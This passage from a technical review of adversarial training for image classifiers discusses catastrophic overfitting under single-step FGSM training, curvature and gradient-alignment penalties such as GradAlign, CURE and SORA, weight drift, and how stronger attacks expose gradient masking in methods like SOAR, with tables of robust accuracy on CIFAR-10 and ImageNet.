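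The link between γ and robustness in this table is partly true by definition, because the inequality above implies that a network that resists the training attack but fails against a stronger one must have a large γ. The comparison does show that weakening the inner attack, with no other change to the training, is enough to produce such a network. The objective of the inner steps also matters. The LLR network, trained with two steps that maximised the linearisation error instead of the loss, avoided the collapse, and its γ on test images was comparable to that of a network trained against 20 steps of PGD.

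*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* compares a gradient penalty with FGSM training of a Swin Transformer on ImageNet, using attacks of size 4/255 that each start from a random point. After 43 passes through the data, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy under ten steps of PGD was only 0.8 percentage points below that of the gradient-penalised network. It then collapsed, and after 57 passes it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100 steps of PGD. The gradient-penalised network did not collapse in 100 passes.

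The hump example suggests why. A network can resist FGSM with a steep slope at the original image if the loss comes back down by the end of the step, but a gradient penalty discourages that steep slope. Mehouachi and Jabari found that gradients grow when an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network collapses. The loss is steep and strongly curved, and one step jumps over its peak. In an overconfident network, by contrast, small gradients at the original image hide the high worst-case loss.

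### Random starts and shorter steps

Wong, Rice and Kolter reduced the problem by starting FGSM from a random point in the cube, taking a step of 1.25ε and clipping the result back to the cube. They suggested that this helps because the network sees more varied perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that explanation by training against ten-step PGD while forcing every perturbation to a corner of the cube. This removed interior perturbations, but robust accuracy at 8/255 was 50.64%, about the same as the 50.48% from ordinary PGD training.

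They argued instead that the random start mainly shortens the perturbation. For a random start and a step of length α, they proved that the average Euclidean length is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With α = 1.25ε, this length is 0.89 times that of an FGSM perturbation. At ε = 8/255, that is equivalent to moving every pixel by about 7/255. In the quadratic model, the linearisation error is proportional to the square of the length, so it would be about 21% smaller.

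FGSM with a shorter step and no random start did about as well as FGSM with a random start, as expected if the length of the perturbation is what matters. With training stopped before any collapse, a fixed step of 7/255 gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full FGSM step. Neither the shorter step nor the random start works at every radius. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest radius at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy at 10/255 was zero.

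Shortening the step is one way to avoid the collapse, but later methods can also avoid it with longer perturbations. N-FGSM, a method of de Jorge and colleagues, adds stronger noise to the image before the step. *SORA* adds noise of up to ε and then moves each pixel by a random amount of up to 2ε. Neither method clips the result back to the cube. If the noise and the step direction in *SORA* are independent, its perturbation is typically √(5/3), or about 1.29, times as long as that of FGSM.

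### Penalising the nonlinearity

If nonlinearity produces the collapse, penalising it during FGSM training should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure nonlinearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the surrounding cube:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\eta}\,\cos\big(\nabla L(x),\,\nabla L(x+\eta)\big)$$

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* measures gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the cube of allowed perturbations around it. Alignment is one if the loss is linear in the cube and close to zero if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. It fell sharply when the paper's FGSM-trained network collapsed. The collapse also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer, where even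 one filter could make the loss highly nonlinear near an image, so the collapse does not require depth.

The GradAlign training method adds a penalty to the FGSM loss when gradient alignment is low. It prevented the collapse at every radius tested and came close to ten-step PGD training. Alignment compares only the directions of gradients, so the loss can still steepen where the gradient's direction stays the same, as in logistic regression. Controlling direction is enough for FGSM, which needs the right direction but not an accurate prediction of the loss.

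Rocamora and colleagues' method, ELLE, penalises the random-point linearity error described earlier. It needs no extra input gradients, whereas GradAlign has to differentiate gradients. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also penalises the error of the linear approximation, and uses a scaled step size as well.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) lists AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for many such methods, with standard deviations across runs, from a common benchmark. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint that does best under ten-step PGD on held-out images, so the result for a run that collapses usually comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

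| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% |
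| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

GradAlign improves on plain FGSM by 3 to 11 points and varies little between runs. ELLE is unreliable on CIFAR-10, where its standard deviation is 25 points. For example, two runs at about 47% and a third at about 3% could produce that spread. A likely reason is that random points provide little information about curvature along the few directions that an attack exploits.

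Huang and colleagues measure curvature where FGSM training is most likely to fail. Their penalty is the length of the difference between the gradients at the two ends of the FGSM step:

$$L(x+\varepsilon s) + \lambda\,\|\nabla L(x+\varepsilon s) - \nabla L(x)\|, \qquad s = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x))$$

CURE penalizes a similar difference but trains on the loss at the original image. In the hump example, the slope is 12 at one end of the step and −12 at the other, so this penalty would be large. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 9.1% to 45.8%, compared with 44.4% for PGD training. Clean accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 74.6% for PGD training, and 50 passes through the data took 106 minutes, compared with 214 for PGD training. Attacks computed on other networks fooled the CURE-trained network less often than PGD on its own gradients, which is some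 evidence that the gain is real.

Huang and colleagues also tracked this curvature during training. With plain FGSM, it stayed low at first, then surged as accuracy under PGD collapsed. With PGD training, it stayed low throughout.

Other experiments show that training can avoid the collapse without an explicit penalty to enforce linearity. N-FGSM does about as well as GradAlign on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on Tiny-ImageNet. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified GradAlign step by step. Aligning logits instead of gradients halved the training time and improved the results. They then found that they could drop the alignment and keep only the noise added to the images. These results do not rule out the curvature account, because the noise may itself make the loss more linear.

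Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, concluded from experiments with a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. The bound of 2γ proves that it is sufficient when local linearity is measured by γ. It is also plausible that high local linearity is not necessary, because a loss can steepen or bend considerably and still be highest near the corner that FGSM chooses.

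### Step sizes and early warning in SORA

The hump in the earlier example shows up at half the full step but not at the full step itself. *SORA* looked for this pattern in a collapsed network, trained with FGSM steps of 8/255, by attacking it with steps of different lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. For steps against the gradient's sign, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting because the network resists some step lengths but not others.

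At small steps the accuracy changed smoothly, which suggests that a quadratic model describes the loss close to the image. The step-size rule described earlier is based on this model. In the hump example, the slopes at the start and end of the full step are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the rule correctly halves the step to reach the peak.

*SORA* also measures nonlinearity with PertAlign, the cosine of the angle between the gradients at the two ends of the step. PertAlign resembles gradient alignment but uses the attacked point as the second point instead of a random one. It needs no gradients beyond those that the step-size rule already uses.

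A lemma relates PertAlign to the Hessian. After a small step αv from an image with gradient g, the new gradient is approximately g + αHv. The part of αHv that is parallel to g changes only the gradient's length. The perpendicular part turns the gradient by an angle of about α|(Hv)_⊥|/|g|, and the cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2. Therefore

$$1 - \mathrm{PertAlign} \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{|(Hv)_\perp|^2}{|g|^2}$$

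If v has unit length, the right-hand side is at most α²C²/2, where C is the normalised curvature. A network with low normalised curvature must therefore have high PertAlign for small steps. The bound is uninformative for long steps, because at the crossover radius, α = 2/C, it reaches 2, the largest value that one minus a cosine can take. PertAlign also doesn't detect curvature that changes the slope without turning the gradient, unless the slope reverses.

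During FGSM training on CIFAR-10, PertAlign and gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, but the accuracies under FGSM and PGD did not visibly separate until around batch 3,825. ELLE's measure and the share of images whose loss was lower after the attack changed later. The 50-batch warning is short, but long enough for a method that adjusts its step after every batch.

The adjustment matters most on difficult data. The next table compares AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, and on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet. The AAER method penalises attacked images with unusually low losses.

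| Training | PathMNIST: clean | PathMNIST: robust | ImageNet-100: clean | ImageNet-100: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

SORA used the same settings on all six datasets and four architecture families in the paper. On PathMNIST, replacing its adaptive step size cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random variation between pixels lowered it by only 0.2 points, so this test gives little support to the paper's claim that varied perturbations are important in themselves.

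On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest permitted step in all but a few early batches. Its curvature estimate hardly affected training, so its success there must come mainly from other features, such as the noise or the longer steps. PathMNIST gives better evidence that responding to curvature prevents the collapse, because the step size kept changing throughout training.

### Drift in the weights

Pan looked for the cause of the collapse in the network's weights. He retrained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved the weights every 100 batches, together with a moving average of the weights over recent batches. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell from 0.82 to zero. With the averaged weights, accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% during the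 same period.

He then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along any line he tested. On the lines that ended in a collapsed network, roughly three quarters of the robustness disappeared with no improvement in training loss. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss, so training does not push them back.

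This is evidence against the idea that the network collapses because it has found a much better way to reduce the FGSM loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a jump in FGSM accuracy, which suggests that the loss does fall eventually, but the fall may be a consequence of the collapse rather than its cause.

However, the training loss is less flat than the 7.5% suggests. The benchmark trains with label smoothing of 0.4, so the target gives the correct class a probability of only about 0.6. The cross-entropy therefore can't fall below 1.4, compared with 2.3 for a uniform guess. If Pan's measurement includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change from a loss of 1.9 is 0.14, almost a third of the most that training could still lower it.

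To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best value. He applied this to a fast training method that also penalises differences between the logits of clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none collapsed with it. With the reset, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.45%, similar to PGD training with averaged weights. The timing of the reset mattered. On one run, a threshold of ten points delayed it by one pass through the data, and the network ended with 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed time, without trying to detect collapse, also prevented collapse on that run.

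These controls show that the recent history of the weights affects whether a run collapses. They are weaker evidence for the drift account in plain FGSM training, where Pan made his main measurements. Resets raised accuracy there only to 38.34%, because the averaged weights deteriorated too. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift. Random wandering would largely cancel in an average, so something must push the weights steadily towards collapse, and the account does not explain what.

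### Concentrated gradients

Mehouachi and Jabari argue that the collapse begins when the gradient concentrates in a few pixels. They measure concentration with a participation ratio, which also gives the angle between the gradient and its vector of signs:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \frac{\|g\|_1^2}{\|g\|_2^2}, \qquad \cos\big(g,\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}}$$

If all 3,072 slopes of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, the ratio is 3,072 and the cosine is one. If 30 slopes have the same size and the rest are close to zero, the ratio is about 30 and the cosine is about 0.1. FGSM still moves every pixel by the full ε, so most of the perturbation then depends on the signs of near-zero slopes, which a slight change in the gradient could flip. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the ratio dropped sharply as the collapse began.

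In one comparison, one-step adversarial training collapsed at a per-pixel radius of 8/255 but not at a Euclidean radius of 32/255. These settings differ in the length of the perturbation as well as the norm. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74 on CIFAR-10, about 14 times the other radius. The difference in stability could come entirely from the linear approximation being more accurate over the shorter distance.

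Their method replaces FGSM's max norm with a p-norm and chooses p separately for each image. It lowers p when the gradient is concentrated, which makes the perturbation depend on the sizes of the slopes as well as their signs. On ImageNet at 6/255, it reached 19.79% accuracy under PGD, compared with 17.12% for N-FGSM and 0.08% for FGSM. It uses no noise and no curvature penalty, and in a separate benchmark its training took 2% longer than FGSM's.

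Lowering p also shortens the perturbation, though. The longest perturbation within a p-norm radius ε has Euclidean length ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p), which for CIFAR-10 and p = 32 is 22% shorter than FGSM's. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation would therefore also predict the method's success.

The theory behind the method leads back to curvature as well. For a Euclidean attack, Mehouachi and Jabari write the best perturbation as one that reproduces itself when the attacker recomputes the gradient there and takes a full step from the original image. They prove that the first such repetition changes the perturbation by at most K times its length, where

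$$K = 2\varepsilon\,\frac{\|H\|}{|g|}$$

K is 2ε times the normalised curvature. By their analysis, repeated steps converge when K is below one, which means ε is less than a quarter of the crossover radius. When K is close to zero, a second step barely changes the attack, and one-step training is safe. Gradient concentration makes the gradient's signs more sensitive to changes in its direction, but this harms FGSM only if the gradient changes within the cube.

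### Curvature as cause and symptom

Every collapse involves nonlinearity on the affected images, because FGSM can miss a much higher loss only if γ is large. The timing suggests that the nonlinearity comes first. The 50-batch warning in *SORA* is one piece of evidence. Pan also found that the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD fell. He saw this in all three runs that he measured at this resolution.

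The penalties are stronger evidence because they change the nonlinearity directly. GradAlign and the penalty of Huang and colleagues both prevent the collapse while keeping FGSM as the training attack. They may also affect the network in other ways, such as by shrinking gradients, but their success is most naturally explained by curvature contributing to the collapse.

Curvature also explains why a collapsed network does not recover. Once FGSM steps over the peak of the loss, the attacked images are no longer harder than the originals, and training on them resembles training on clean images. That kind of training produces highly curved losses, so FGSM keeps stepping over the peak. PGD training can break this cycle because it recomputes the gradient after each step and can stop near the peak.

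Curvature does not explain why the loss surface starts to bend after many passes of stable training. Drift in the weights and concentrated gradients are possible causes, and both are compatible with the bending then causing the network to lose its robustness.

One of Pan's runs is harder to classify. At the end of training, the network had 59.2% accuracy under PGD on held-out images, and the cosine between its FGSM and PGD perturbations was 0.854. Both values looked healthy. But on the test set, its accuracy was 25.6% under 50 steps of PGD and 7.57% under AutoAttack. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the held-out images. The run shows that a measurement on one set of images can miss a collapse on another. It is not evidence that a collapse can happen without nonlinearity, because the cosine was measured on images where the network still resisted PGD.

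## Testing with stronger attacks whether robustness is real

Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and the bound can be very loose if the attack is weak. This is a serious concern with gradient and curvature penalties, because they change the same quantities that determine PGD's search direction. A penalty may make a network robust, or it may only make adversarial examples harder to find with PGD.

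### Gradient masking and its forms

Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead an attack to them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, and they demonstrated an attack that does not need the model's gradients. The attacker uses the target model to label about 100 images and trains a substitute model on those labels. The attacker then changes the images in directions that alter the substitute's output, labels them with the target again and retrains the substitute. FGSM on the substitute produces images that often fool the target too.

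On MNIST, with 800 labels and a radius of 0.3, this attack made a model hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of the test images and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%. Papernot and colleagues also applied the attack to decision trees, which have no gradients.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits each defence's own paper had set. Adversarial training against PGD, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255.

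In the seven broken defences, the masking came from the design. Some contained non-differentiable steps, some added randomness, and some ran computations so long that the gradients vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues call these obfuscated gradients and distinguish them from masking that a network learns during training. Gradient and curvature penalties add no such components, so any masking they produce is learned. Learned masking can arise because the gradients vanish or point in the wrong direction.

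Gradients vanish when a network is so confident that the cross-entropy flattens, as in the logistic regression example. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny gradient still gives it a direction, but a gradient of exactly zero does not. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two-class networks trained on images from voting ballots. These networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and the paper attributes the zero gradients to limited floating-point precision. Attacking a modified loss built from the logits overcame this problem.

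Gradients can also be large enough to follow but point an attack in the wrong direction. Suppose a network's logits are linear and the attacker can move a distance of 1. The correct class leads class A by 2 and class B by 6. Moving in one direction lowers the lead over A by up to 1, and moving in a perpendicular direction lowers the lead over B by up to 6.5. The attacker can therefore reach B but not A.

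However, cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its current probability, and A is 55 times as probable as B, so the gradient points mainly towards A. PGD from the original image follows the gradient to the edge of the allowed region and stops at a local peak of the loss, where the correct class still leads A by 1 and B by about 5.5. An attack aimed at B succeeds at once. Multiplying all the logits by ten would turn the gradient even further towards A, so high confidence can misdirect an attack as well as flatten the loss.

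Both kinds of masking seem to occur in ordinary networks. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports that ten steps of PGD failed to fool an ordinary Swin Transformer on 2.77% of ImageNet images, although AutoAttack fooled it on every image. The summed slopes on those 2.77% averaged 546, so the gradients were steep on average but did not lead PGD to an error. PGD also failed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on a few images, but the gradients on those images had almost vanished.

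### What each test can detect

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking, most of which follow from the principle that giving an attacker more freedom cannot make the best attack worse. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one, and an attack that uses the network's gradients should do at least as well as one that does not. A larger radius should produce more errors, and an unlimited radius should produce an error on every image. A search through 100,000 random points should not find an adversarial example where a gradient-based attack found none. If any of these checks fails, the attack is missing adversarial examples that exist.

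Adding steps to an attack reveals when it stopped too early, or when the network resists only single-step attacks, as happens after catastrophic overfitting. Restarting from other random points helps when an attack gets stuck at different local peaks of the loss, but all the runs can share the same weakness.

Changing the loss often helps more than repeating the attack. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020), Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues attacked ten CIFAR-10 defences with 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy, then with their own attack, GAMA, which maximises

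$$\max_{j\neq y} p_j(x+\delta) - p_y(x+\delta) + \lambda\,\|p(x+\delta)-p(x)\|^2$$

Here p is the vector of class probabilities and y is the correct class. The last term rewards any large change in the probabilities, which smooths the search early on, and its weight λ then falls to zero. The attack starts from a random corner of the allowed cube, far from the flat region that may surround the image.

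A single run of GAMA lowered accuracy 2.1 to 5.4 points further than PGD on the cross-entropy did. Running it five times lowered accuracy by less than another half point. A version that targets the five most likely wrong classes in turn was the strongest attack on all ten defences, leaving accuracy 2.3 to 6.1 points lower than PGD did. PGD on the cross-entropy therefore normally overestimates robust accuracy by about this much, even for adversarially trained networks.

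GAMA's loss uses probabilities, which also flatten out when a network is very confident. A loss built on logits, such as the ratio in AutoAttack, avoids this problem.

Gradient-free attacks test whether a model seems robust only because its gradients mislead gradient-based attacks such as PGD, a problem called gradient masking. One gradient-free attack, SPSA, estimates the slope from differences in the loss at small random steps on either side of the current point. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied SPSA to classifiers that compare an input with stored examples. SPSA was weaker than PGD against most of them, so the paper concludes that their gradients are not masked, but it found masking in one type that uses the Laplace kernel.

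The negative results are weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. SPSA used only 16 or 32 samples per gradient estimate, so it may have been weak for reasons unrelated to the networks. Its test steps were at most 0.001 long, about a quarter of one brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the loss is flat over a distance longer than these steps, SPSA finds no more slope than backpropagation does.

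*Keep It Real* (2025) uses a more direct check on defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. For one compression model, replacing the real gradient with random noise gave about the same result. The gradient evidently carried little useful information, and the paper attributes the model's apparent robustness to masking.

Transferred attacks use another network's gradients, so they can succeed when the target's own gradients are useless. If the target resists direct PGD, low accuracy under a transferred attack is strong evidence of gradient masking. High accuracy under a transferred attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, because perturbations made for one network often fail on another. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-10 had 77.19% accuracy under transferred PGD but 42.86% under PGD on its own gradients.

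Increasing the radius tests the attack itself, because every classifier must fail at a large enough radius. The worst-case loss also cannot decrease as the radius grows, since the larger region contains the smaller one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found that the success of a PGD attack on one network did not rise steadily with the radius, so the attack was missing adversarial examples at some radii. *Keep It Real* argues that if a model consistently fails at large radii, its robustness at smaller ones is probably genuine. But a network can pass this test and still cause PGD to miss adversarial examples near the image, as SOAR shows below.

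No combination of these tests proves that a network is robust. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender must show that no attack can succeed, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, notes that there is no unified way to detect masking across deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems. It also describes work by Li and colleagues, who attribute overestimates of robustness in TRADES to masking that some hyperparameter settings trigger. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, so even networks trained this way need these checks.

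### How SOAR limits the second-order increase

The second-order adversarial regulariser (SOAR) of Ma and colleagues passed several of these tests before it failed others. It penalises an upper bound on the quadratic model's worst-case loss. To derive the bound, they put the gradient g and the Hessian H into a single matrix:

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} H & g \\ g^{\top} & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \delta' = \begin{bmatrix} \delta \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

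Multiplying out δ'^⊤Mδ' gives δ^⊤Hδ + 2g·δ + 1, so the quadratic model becomes

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta'^{\top}M\delta' - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Enclosing the allowed cube in a ball limits the squared length of δ to dε², where d is the number of pixel values. The squared length of δ' is then at most dε² + 1, and δ'^⊤Mδ' is at most dε² + 1 times the largest absolute eigenvalue of M. That eigenvalue is no larger than the Frobenius norm of M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To avoid computing M, Ma and colleagues estimate this norm from random vectors z with independent standard normal components:

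$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \Big(L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta\Big) \;\le\; L(x) + \frac{d\varepsilon^2+1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|Mz| - \frac{1}{2}$$

The last step contains a small error. The average of |Mz|² equals the squared Frobenius norm, as in the derivation of CURE, but the average of |Mz| can be up to 20% below the norm. The right-hand side can therefore fall below the true maximum. The error matters little for training because it changes the penalty's effective weight only by a modest factor.

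The bound can also overestimate the increase in loss. For a constant loss, whose gradient and Hessian are zero, the Frobenius norm of M is 1, and at 8/255 the bound still allows an increase of about 1.5.

In practice, SOAR draws one random vector z for each image and estimates Hz from a difference of gradients. Ma and colleagues compared 1, 10 and 100 vectors and found nearly the same regularised loss each time, 10.58 at the start of training and about 1.56 at the end. The starting values probably match because of a cap of 10 on the penalty, so only the later values are informative.

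The method was slower than the adversarial training it was meant to replace. One pass through the data with a WideResNet took 26.5 minutes, compared with 19 minutes for training against ten-step PGD. The method also did not improve robustness in networks with batch normalisation, so the main experiments used a ResNet-10 without batch normalisation.

### The repair and the later failure

When Ma and colleagues took the derivatives at the original images, the network became almost completely confident, and a transferred attack showed that its robustness was not real. Two further checks supported this conclusion. On average, only 1,043 of the 3,072 components of its gradient were non-zero, whereas all 3,072 were non-zero in an adversarially trained network. With the radius raised to 1, the full pixel range, the network still had 9.7% accuracy under PGD, which is close to chance for ten classes.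 The random starting noise at that radius would probably lower the accuracy to about chance by itself, so the gradient steps seem to have added almost nothing.

They fixed this by computing the derivatives at a point reached by adding random noise to the image and taking one attack step. This point is at most half the radius away from the image, and the penalty covers another half radius around the point.

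The repaired network passed the same checks. Its gradient had 3,069 non-zero components on average, and its accuracy fell to 0% at radius 1. The next table compares it with an adversarially trained ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SimBA is a gradient-free attack that tries small changes and keeps those that lower the probability of the correct class. The last four rows are the four attacks that make up AutoAttack.

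| Attack | Adversarial training | SOAR |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 42.86% | 56.06% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 42.17% | 54.69% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 50 restarts | 42.55% | 54.20% |
| PGD transferred from an ordinary ResNet-10 | 77.19% | 79.25% |
| SimBA | 47.27% | 68.57% |
| Automatic PGD, cross-entropy | 41.57% | 53.40% |
| Automatic PGD, targeted logit loss | 38.99% | 18.25% |
| FAB, targeted | 39.68% | 20.22% |
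| Square Attack | 47.84% | 35.94% |

SOAR looks better than adversarial training in the first six rows and much worse in the last three. Adding steps or restarts to PGD lowers SOAR's accuracy by less than two points, but switching to the targeted attack on the logits lowers it by almost 38. The same switch lowers the accuracy of adversarial training by about four points.

SOAR's accuracy is also 33 points lower under Square Attack than under SimBA, although these two gradient-free attacks are about equally strong against the adversarially trained network. A likely reason is that SimBA uses the probability of the correct class, which barely changes while a network is very confident, whereas Square Attack compares logits. Ma and colleagues had argued that attacks like SimBA resist gradient masking because they use only the model's scores, but this does not help if the scores barely change.

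Under the Euclidean norm, SOAR failed almost completely against the stronger attack. At radius 1.74, its accuracy was 51.37% under automatic PGD on the cross-entropy and 0.97% under the targeted logit loss. Adversarial training had accuracies of 24.61% and 22.00% under the same two attacks.

### Three explanations for SOAR's failure

Ma and colleagues suggest that SOAR may have overfitted to attacks that use the cross-entropy loss, may partly rely on gradient masking, or may have a second-order bound that is still too inaccurate at the full radius.

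The first two explanations largely overlap. If PGD on the cross-entropy misses adversarial examples that another attack finds at the same radius, its gradients have failed to lead it to them, which is masking by definition. Overfitting to the cross-entropy could be how the masking arose. Square Attack provides separate evidence of masking because it uses no gradients and still beats PGD on the cross-entropy by 17 points, which is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues list. Against the adversarially trained network, it is weaker than PGD, as expected.

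Misleading gradients probably cause this masking. Exact zeros in the gradient cannot explain it, since nearly all the components were non-zero. SOAR's average confidence of 97.71% would make the cross-entropy favour whichever wrong class is currently most probable, as in the example with classes A and B. But the experiments do not isolate this effect, because the attack on the logits was also targeted. Square Attack was not targeted and still did much better than PGD, so the choice of target class is probably not the whole explanation.

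The losses on attacked images also suggest that the loss changes steeply near the decision boundary. At the end of training, the average loss under 20-step PGD was 7.0. If the network still classified about 56% of those images correctly, the loss on the fooled images must have averaged at least 13, because with ten classes a correct prediction has a loss of at most 2.3. The network was therefore extremely confident in its errors too, and the loss rose from a flat region on one side of the boundary to very high values on the other.

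An inaccurate bound would explain why SOAR is less robust at larger radii. Under the targeted logit loss, its accuracy was 52.64% at 4/255, 33.22% at 6/255 and 18.25% at 8/255, compared with 60.11%, 49.65% and 38.99% for adversarial training. SOAR bounds the quadratic model and not the true loss, so a small bound does not guarantee a low loss. A loose bound on the true loss would still guarantee one if training made the bound small enough. At the end of training, SOAR's regularised loss averaged about 1.6, while PGD found an average loss of 7.0. The two figures cover different regions, so the gap between them does not measure the error exactly, but it suggests that the quadratic model failed to capture most of the worst-case loss.

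The penalty in the half-radius repair covers a region around a point that has already moved in one direction, so it also misses much of the allowed cube on the opposite side. An attack that targets a different class may move into that uncovered part. This could contribute to the failure under targeted attacks, although nobody has tested it.

SOAR left so many adversarial examples in place because its bound was inaccurate, and masking kept PGD from finding them. Ma and colleagues argue that SOAR is not a failed defence, because defences that rely entirely on masking fall to 0% accuracy under attacks that do not use gradients. At 8/255, SOAR retains some robustness that an ordinary network lacks, but the published attacks show that its accuracy in the worst case is at most 18.25%, less than half that of adversarial training.

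### Penalised networks that passed

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested their CURE-trained WideResNet for gradient masking by running PGD for more steps and by using SPSA, a gradient-free attack. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 41.4% under 20 steps of PGD and 41.1% under both 40 and 100 steps. Its accuracy under SPSA was 44.5%, so SPSA was the weaker attack, as expected without gradient masking. They also compared the gap between the logits of the correct and adversarial classes after each attack on 1,000 images. SPSA found a clearly stronger perturbation than PGD for only a few images.

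SOAR would also have passed a test with more attack steps, so the stronger evidence for CURE comes from the later multi-targeted attack of Qin and colleagues, which lowered the original CURE network's accuracy by only a further 3.5 points, to 37.57%. CURE may have done better than SOAR because it compares gradients across most of the attack radius, whereas SOAR uses a step of 0.01.

Ma and colleagues could not reproduce CURE's results with either the published code or their own. This casts doubt on how reliably the method works, but not on the robustness of the network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested. Qin and colleagues also trained a robust network with CURE.

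The audit of the gradient-penalised Swin Transformer was more thorough. The model's accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 was 54% under 100 steps of PGD and 51.58% under AutoAttack. Doubling the iterations of every AutoAttack component except Square Attack raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02 points. Adding an untargeted version of FAB and another PGD attack on the logits raised it by 0.08 points and took more than five times as much computation.

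Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried attacks that should be weaker, and these did leave accuracy higher. It was 63.59% under perturbations transferred from an adversarially trained Swin, and 65% under PGD that stepped along the gradient itself instead of its signs, with the same per-pixel limit. Accuracy under PGD fell smoothly towards zero as the radius grew.

The gap between attacks is larger in the CIFAR-10 version of this experiment, but the same gap appears without the penalty. The next table compares each network's accuracy under PGD on the cross-entropy with its accuracy under the strongest attack. The two ResNet-18 networks come from the same experiment, which ran PGD with 50 steps and five restarts.

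| Network | PGD | Strongest attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR, CIFAR-10 | 56.1% | 18.3% | 37.8 |
| CURE, CIFAR-10 | 41.1% | 37.6% | 3.5 |
| Gradient-penalised ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 46.7% | 39.6% | 7.1 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.9% | 42.1% | 6.8 |
| Gradient-penalised Swin, ImageNet | 54.0% | 51.6% | 2.4 |

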